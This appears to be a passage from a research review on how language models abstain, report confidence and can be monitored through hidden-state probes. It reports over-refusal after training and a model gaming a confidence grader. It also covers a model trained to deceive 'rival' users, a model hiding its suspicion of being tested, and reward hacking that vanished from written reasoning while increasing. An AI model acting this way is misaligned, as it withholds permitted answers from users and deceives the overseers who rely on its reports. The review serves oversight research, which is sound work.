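The two versions of the test are not directly comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Easier questions therefore can't explain the rise from 4.8 to 54, and the real improvement may be larger. There is also little sign that developers trained their models on the test's public questions. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

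### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a known answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions to which no definite answer is appropriate. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the user asks how much to give her without stating her weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, call for an opinion, or concern something nobody knows or events after the model's training data ended. The researchers also made new maths and science questions by taking existing ones and deleting the information given before the question itself. They measured how often models abstained on such questions, counting replies that pointed out the missing information as abstentions.

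The results for 20 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and o1, varied widely. Models almost always abstained on one set of questions whose answers are famously unknown, and almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, and found that training the models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on maths questions, where the same training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning models often made up information missing from the question, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but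 not in their final answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without much increase in unnecessary refusals. This counts against their view that models fail to abstain because of a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. The models could evidently recognize some of the questions that called for abstention, but did not abstain without being told to.

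Most of this benchmark also tests something other than self-knowledge. To notice that the dog's weight is missing, a model has to read the prompt carefully, and knowing what it learned in training would not help. The questions about recent events come closest to testing the boundary of what the model knows.

Reasoning still makes some newer models less willing to abstain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, when Beam was given factual questions it had declined at its low reasoning setting, it answered 41% of them wrongly at its high setting. Training that included rewards for abstaining reduced this to 12%. Longer reasoning therefore need not cause the side effect that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

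### Rewards for declining

Early attempts to teach abstention used example answers. *R-Tuning* (2023) compared a model's answers with an answer key, then fine-tuned the model to express certainty about questions it had got right and uncertainty about the rest. The refusal training that did little to prevent the associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' study worked similarly.

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward determines which become more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that earn more than the group's average reward more likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

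*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthRL as giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. A hospital might want a stricter threshold than a quiz app, but if developers fix the penalty during training, they need a separate model for each. He and colleagues instead trained one model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt.

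An earlier attempt at this failed because the model abstained equally often whatever the target was. He and colleagues traced the failure to the way GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a model gives one wrong answer and declines three times, a penalty of 1 puts the wrong answer 0.75 below the average. The standard deviation is 0.43, so the answer's adjusted reward is −1.73. With a penalty of 9, the distance is 6.75 and the standard deviation is 3.90, so the adjusted reward is again −1.73. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right, wrong and declined answers, and such groups were rare.

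The researchers removed this division and scaled down the rewards for strict targets as training went on, so that very large penalties would not dominate. After this training, when the stated target was raised from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion weights declined rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, which was still nine points short of the 90% target.

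It did much worse on factual recall. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. A model that always gave wrong answers would fall short by 45 points. They trained their larger model, with 30 billion weights, on maths problems and questions from the HotpotQA dataset. It fell short by 21 points on questions from AA-Omniscience and 37 points on a version of SimpleQA. As with P(IK), a threshold learned on some questions did not carry over reliably to others.

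### When training leads to constant refusal

Training with a severe penalty for wrong answers can make a model refuse almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school maths problems with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. Before training, the model declined 2% of the test problems, and 70.1% of its attempted answers were right. Answering would therefore break even on average at L = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The table shows the results after 100 training steps at four penalties.

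| Penalty relative to 2.34 | L | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | about 6% |
| four times | 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% in two runs |

A model that maximized its expected reward would decide problem by problem, so even with a penalty of L = 9.38 it would answer any problem it was almost certain to solve. But at this penalty the trained model declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At penalties below 2.34 it made the opposite mistake, answering most of the problems on which its chance of success was too low to justify an answer. Its average accuracy influenced its behaviour more than its chance of solving the particular problem did.

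The third row, at 1.25 times the critical penalty, shows that a model can also keep answering when the penalty is slightly too high. Answering lost points on average at first, but training raised the accuracy of attempted answers past the required 75% within 40 steps, before the model stopped attempting them. At four times the critical penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between getting better at a task and giving up on it. The run at 1.25 times was also the most selective, declining 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts but only 1% of the easier ones.

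Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a much faster collapse in answering on trivia questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. On 500 new questions that the model could usually answer correctly, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so the training had made it less willing to answer while leaving its knowledge almost intact.

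In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The model went on answering the easy questions, which showed that learning to refuse hard questions had made it refuse easy ones too. The refusals spread because the same weights control the decision on every question.

Developers usually include a term in training that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this pull can't be relied on here. If p is the probability of answering, the effects of both the reward and the pull on the decision to answer are proportional to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is one half, but p eventually fell to 0.00002, where the factor is about 12,500 times smaller. By then training could barely change the decision in either direction. Meanwhile, the average reward had risen towards zero, because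 a model that never answers never loses points, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-weight model, the probability of answering stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps before the model resumed answering many of the questions. The collapse also isn't inevitable, since TruthRL reduced hallucination without constant refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's penalty was mild and that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to yield a higher average reward than refusing. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it on TruthRL's data. Their own experiments used small models from one family and forced the decision into the first word of the reply, so they don't show how often free-form training would fail this way.

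A model can retain information even when its answers no longer reflect it. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model to judge whether a statement follows from given rules, using a reward that encouraged unproved claims that it does. In some runs, the model ended up claiming this almost every time. A probe they had fitted before the training could still distinguish statements that follow from those that don't in these collapsed models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. They did not repeat this test on the models that refused almost everything.

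### Rewards for accurate confidence

Che and colleagues' remedy is to have the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. Developers then show users only the answers above a confidence threshold, which they can change without retraining the model. Damani and colleagues had used a similar reward in 2025, in a method called RLCR. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is highest, at q², when the model states q as its confidence. The model therefore gains both by being more accurate and by stating its confidence honestly.

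Without the point for a right answer, the reward would be only 1 minus the squared error, and a model could game it. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly would earn 0.79 on average if it honestly stated 30%, but 1 if it gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and stated 0%. Che and colleagues prove that this reward pushes accuracy down on any question where the model's chance of being right is below one half, so the resulting model would be well calibrated but less accurate.

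The remedy worked in their experiments when right answers were given enough weight. In the small model, the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A linear probe produced these confidence scores from the model's hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show that the same reward would make a model's stated confidence accurate. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence mainly follows commitment to an answer is a reason to doubt that it would.

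RLCR, which does train stated confidence, gave mixed results in tests by He and colleagues. In the 30-billion-weight model, it removed the average shortfall on competition maths, which was 22 points after ordinary training, but the shortfall on AA-Omniscience questions was 27 points with either method. In the smaller model, RLCR reduced the AA-Omniscience shortfall from 29 points to 23. Recalling a fact, unlike solving a maths problem, gives the model no worked solution to judge.

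The researchers also calculated an overall score in which wrong answers lose more points at stricter targets and abstaining earns zero. On both sets of factual questions, the models trained with their own method, with RLCR, and with ordinary training all scored below zero at both model sizes, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### How Reflection trained Beam

Reflection gives an unusually detailed account of abstention training in a large released model. It had four steps:

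1. Generate short factual questions from web pages in the model's pretraining data, and check the answers with a search.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, about two thirds abstentions and one third right answers. These came from repeated answers by an earlier version of Beam. The abstentions were on questions it never got right, and the right answers were on questions it never got wrong.
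3. Sample 16 answers to each new question, and keep only questions whose answers earn different rewards.
4. Train with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

Subtracting 0.5 from these rewards and doubling the result gives 1, 0 and −1, so the threshold is the same as TruthRL's. The second step was necessary because Beam rarely abstained at first, and a reward can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. These questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning.

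Reflection first tried a reward with five levels. A confident right answer earned the most, followed by a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The grader model inferred confidence from the wording of the answers, and Beam learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to three levels and told the grader to penalize replies with several answers and to treat a hedged guess as an abstention. The hedging rule was also meant to stop Beam from refusing outright on other tasks, where a tentative answer is more useful.

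During training, Beam gave fewer confident wrong answers to new questions, while its accuracy on questions whose answers it already knew stayed roughly stable. Reflection concludes that this training changes when the model answers, not what it knows. The test had only 117 questions. Reflection also doesn't report results with individual steps left out, so it is unclear which steps prevented a collapse. The mild penalty and the mixed answers in each group are the most likely candidates, given the findings of Che and colleagues and of Bottman and Oblomkov.

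An effective training method doesn't guarantee a high score. On the public questions from the first version of AA-Omniscience, Beam had a net score of 10.8, while another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had 22.6.

### Knowledge, threshold or discrimination

A net score can rise because a model has learned more, because it answers only when it has a better chance of being right, or because it distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones more accurately. We can estimate from the published figures how often four models were right and wrong. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly.

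| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Better knowledge accounts for a large part of the progress. GPT-5 declined or partly answered only 12% of the questions, so its accuracy would have been at most 51% even if it had known all of those answers. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 68% on a harder set. "Knowledge" here includes what a model can recall by reasoning first, and Calderon and colleagues found that this is a substantial share of it.

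The threshold seems to explain much of the difference between the two newest models in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon leads because the net score weights errors and right answers equally. Fable would lead if each error subtracted less than about half a point, so neither policy is better for every use.

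Carbon must also have some ability to tell which questions it can answer. If it had declined questions at random, it would be as accurate on the rest as on the whole test. It would then have to know about 93% of all the answers, but the most accurate model gets only 68%. By the same reasoning, Claude 4.1 Opus was already somewhat selective in 2025, since 54% of its answers marked right or wrong were right when no model got more than 39% of the whole test right. This selectivity may still come from signs of difficulty that any well-read observer could see.

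It is harder to say whether discrimination has improved. One would need to test a model at several thresholds and plot its error rate against the share of questions it answers. Changing the threshold moves a model along this curve, while better discrimination lowers the curve. AA-Omniscience uses one prompt and one penalty, so it gives only one point for each model. He et al. plotted such curves for their own method and RLCR. Their method could reach stricter thresholds, but the two were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline.

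The training experiments suggest that rewards mostly teach models to act on information they already have. When forced to answer, He and colleagues' larger model was almost exactly as accurate after abstention training (52.4%) as after ordinary training (52.3%). Beam's errors fell without much loss on questions it knew. This requires some ability to tell known questions from unknown ones, but the signal could have been present before training. The rise in scores since 2025 is therefore good evidence that models know more and use more cautious thresholds, but weak evidence that they have become better at recognizing their own errors.

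Current training methods also do little about errors that a model makes every time. If a model answers "Kraków" in all 16 samples, every answer earns the same reward. The model then learns nothing from the question under GRPO, and Reflection's third step removes the question from the training set. Any caution the model learns about such an error must carry over from questions where its answers varied.

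## Using a model's self-knowledge for oversight

Abstention training builds the choice of whether to answer into the model. Operators can also use the model's confidence or hidden states to find outputs that need checking. They might send doubtful answers to a person or a search engine, compare the model's output with its hidden states, or try to tell whether an "I don't know" is sincere.

A signal used to route answers only has to rank right answers above wrong ones on ordinary questions, where the model is trying to be correct. A signal used to check a model's words must add information that a careful reader would miss. A signal used to test sincerity must mean the same thing even when training or instructions lead the model to say something false.

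### Routing doubtful answers

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. A reviewer checks the 200 answers with the lowest confidence and corrects every error among them. If the confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.5, the reviewer finds 20 errors and the other 80 reach the user. At an AUROC of 0.75, about 50 reach the user, and at 0.9 about 24. The table gives the number of errors that reach the user at three error rates. AUROC alone doesn't determine these numbers, so the calculation assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

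| Errors in 1,000 answers | Reach the user at AUROC 0.5 | At AUROC 0.75 | At AUROC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 24 |
| 300 | 240 | 180 | 133 |

In the last row, even a perfect ranking would leave 100 errors unchecked, because the reviewer checks only 200 answers. In the first row, 184 of the 200 answers checked are correct, even at an AUROC of 0.9.

Routing also changes which errors users see. In LLaMA, Cheang and colleagues' probe separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was only 0.69 for associated errors, which come from a learned association. If 70 of the 100 errors are unassociated and 30 are associated, the reviewer misses about 11 unassociated errors and 19 associated ones. Associated errors then make up nearly two thirds of the errors users see, and the model appears most confident on them.

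A reviewer with a fixed number of checks needs only a good ranking of answers by their chance of error, but one who weighs the cost of a check against the cost of an error also needs calibrated probabilities. If a check costs $2 and an uncorrected error costs $50, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 4%. If the stated chance is 4% but the actual chance is 20%, a reviewer following this rule will skip a worthwhile check.

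*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* shows the difference in an 8-billion-parameter model specialized in predicting news events. The model was overconfident. Forecasts made with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those made with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. A probe trained on the model's hidden states had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, but the two were almost equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758). The probe would therefore improve decisions based on cost but would hardly help a reviewer who always checks 200 answers. On questions from a different news source, the probe's calibration error more than tripled to 0.140, though stated confidence still did worse (0.178).

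In a general-purpose model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was also better at ranking than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691. These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because it learned from labelled forecasts and the researchers did not rescale the stated confidence. They did rescale it in a test on competition maths. There, in a model trained to report its confidence accurately, stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

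The researchers also tried to decide how much work each question deserves. For this they used the spread of the model's possible answers instead of the probes, in a larger model with 32 billion weights:

1. Put an empty reasoning section after the question, so that the model has to answer at once.
2. Collect the eight most probable answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one answer dominates.
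4. Use the entropy and similar measures to decide whether to accept the immediate answer or let the model reason.

This cut the generated text by 30–47% and changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. However, reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set, so there was little accuracy to lose.

The researchers also suggest, but did not test, searching for more evidence when the answers are very spread out. In the third of questions with the most spread, the model was right 9% of the time when it answered immediately and 13% after reasoning. In the middle third, it was right 35% and 39% of the time. Reasoning added four points in both groups, or about four questions in each, so these results don't justify using it for one group but not the other. The better argument for searching is that the model fails on nearly all of the questions with the most spread,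 and the prompt contained the correct answer to only 5% of them.

A concentrated spread is a reason to save computation, but the answers still need review. In the third of questions with the least spread, the model was still wrong 44% of the time after reasoning.

A long answer contains many claims, and a reviewer can't tell from a single score which ones to check. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names while a model was still writing. A system could then look up only the flagged name, such as the title of a book the Belgian botanist supposedly wrote.

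### Checking a model's words against its hidden states

A probe isn't needed to find a wrong answer when the error is already visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions from a set of premises. Ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, outperformed probes on the hidden states, and adding the hidden states to those features brought no improvement.

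The ten features did well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. They would probably do worse on a stronger model, whose errors are usually complete, fluent sentences. A probe that nobody has compared with the visible text may only be measuring length, which can be computed directly from the text. The result doesn't show that probes are useless for open-ended writing.

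The probes did add information when every answer had the same form. In the yes-or-no test described earlier, a model with 0.6 billion weights called every conclusion valid, but its probe separated valid from invalid conclusions even when both used the same words in a different order, with an AUROC of about 0.90 on 73 such cases.

A second task asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. Each false answer was the correct endpoint of some other path, so the coordinates alone didn't show whether an answer was true. For paths of two or three moves, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO". For four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.581 and 0.538. A probe can recover a result that the model doesn't express only if the model has at least partly worked it out.

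A small improvement in accuracy can still be useful to a reviewer. The 4-billion-weight model judged 93.2% of the 1,200 conclusions correctly, and its probe judged 95.0% correctly. The probe was right on 52 of the model's 82 errors. Given their overall accuracies, the probe must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would therefore read about 82 answers, 7% of the total, and find 52 of the model's errors. A fair test would compare this method with checking the 82 answers whose "YES" and "NO" scores were closest, which needs no probe.

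The forecasting study used a probe to check the model's written reasoning. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt and asked for the forecast again. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does when the same prompt is rerun, so it gave no sign that the article had mattered. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these 107.

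The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong. Failing to mention an article isn't a lie, and they measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which can miss a change in meaning. The probe also needs the same two runs, with and without the article, and anyone who has both can see the article's influence by comparing the forecasts.

When the researchers added a misleading article instead of removing a real one, reading the model's text was usually enough to see that it had relied on the article. The model followed the false article and cited it openly on 81% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

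### Whether "I don't know" is sincere

A model can falsely deny knowing something without intending to deceive. Che and colleagues' small model, for example, refused trivia questions that it nearly always got right when forced to answer. Forcing an answer is an easy test of sincerity, and a right answer that would be hard to guess shows that the refusal was not due to ignorance.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have been able to give the right one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When a statement of harmful intent preceded each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Weakening one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so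 the model still had most of the information it needed.

Anyone who saw only the answers would have thought Haiku didn't know the correct ones, since guessing gives 50%. The experiment doesn't establish that Haiku withheld the correct answers deliberately, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary.

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a system to report the information it has, even when people can't check the report. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may have information that the diamond is gone even though the picture still shows it in place.

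Suppose people train a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's hidden states and answers questions about the vault. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. It might learn to report what the AI has found out, or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. These two reporters would give the same answers in training and differ only when the camera misleads people.

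*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates a much simpler version of this ambiguity. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write. The table shows the possible cases.

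| User | True value | Expected answer | Score if the probe follows the truth | Score if it follows the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |
| rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards on this game until it answered falsely on every rival trial. A probe fitted to the true value only on ally trials then averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs.

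On ally trials, the truth and the expected answer are the same, so nothing in the probe's training determines which of them it should track. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1, and a score of 0.006 for the truth is also a score of 0.994 for the expected answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Reversing the probe's scores would have ranked nearly every pair of rival trials correctly, so the information about the truth was still there.

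When Jayabahu fitted probes to the true value on ally and rival trials together, they had an AUROC of 1.000 on new rival trials in all three runs. The mixed training set was about twice as large, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from separating truth from the expected answer.

Good results on cooperative cases also can't show which probe to trust. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B with one version of the prompt. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Lu's probes had a related fault, because they followed the model's assessment of its answer even when that assessment was wrong.

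The mixed probes are far from a working lie detector. Fitting them requires examples of deception labeled with the truth, which an auditor won't have for a deception that nobody has caught. The secret value also appears in the prompt, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

Jayabahu therefore made the model infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. The stated value had been readable by layer 4, so this probe probably detected something the model had computed. But no model deceived reliably in this version, and probes fitted on the stated value transferred poorly to inferred values, with an AUROC as low as 0.282.

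A probe for "the model knows this" could fail in the same way. An assistant usually answers when it knows and often declines when it doesn't, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations might detect only whether the model is about to answer. It would then give a low score to every refusal, including those where the model knows the answer but claims not to.

To separate knowing an answer from giving one, researchers would need questions that the model can answer but declines to, and questions that it answers without knowing. They could get the refusals from a model like Che and colleagues', and the guesses by asking any model about obscure botanists. A probe that separates the two might still fail on a model that withholds answers for some other reason.

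### What developers rely on now

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects hidden states.

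*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reading a model's hidden states. The method trains one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and a second copy to rebuild the hidden state from that description, rewarding the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

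This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A sentence could help rebuild the hidden state and still mislead a reader about the model's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, but a monitor that runs on every conversation can't do that each time. Detecting that a model suspects it is being tested is also a different task from detecting that it knows an answer it denies knowing, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

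The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

For now, it is reasonable to check an answer when the model's confidence score is low, and to investigate when the model's words conflict with its hidden states. A high score or a monitor that raises no alert is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because these signals miss errors the model makes consistently and nobody has validated them on models that withhold knowledge.

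### Training on a model's reports

Developers may want to use a model's useful reports in training, but if the training penalizes reports that disclose misbehavior, the model can learn to stop disclosing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Google examined a small training run, not used for any released model, in which training pressure against reward hacking also acted on the model's written reasoning.

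Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who counted only those words would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from 112 to about 459.

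In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline, although it comes from one pair of runs. Even with the pressure, most hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end of training.

Training on self-reports need not make them less reliable. RLCR checks each stated confidence against whether the answer was right, so a model can't increase its reward by always reporting 99% or always reporting 10%. Google's run penalized the model for admitting to hacking, so leaving out the admission could increase its reward whether or not it had stopped hacking.

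This protection works only while the developer has an independent answer key. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model about Curie's birthplace, the reward will favour high confidence in "Kraków". Training then teaches the model to predict the grader's judgments, much as the reporter in the vault example may learn to predict those of the people at the camera.

The forecasting researchers suggest training a model to state its probe's estimate as its own confidence, but they leave open whether this would improve or degrade the signal inside the model. After such training, agreement between the stated confidence and that probe would no longer be independent evidence that either was right. A developer would have to check both against questions with known answers, or against a second probe not used in the training.
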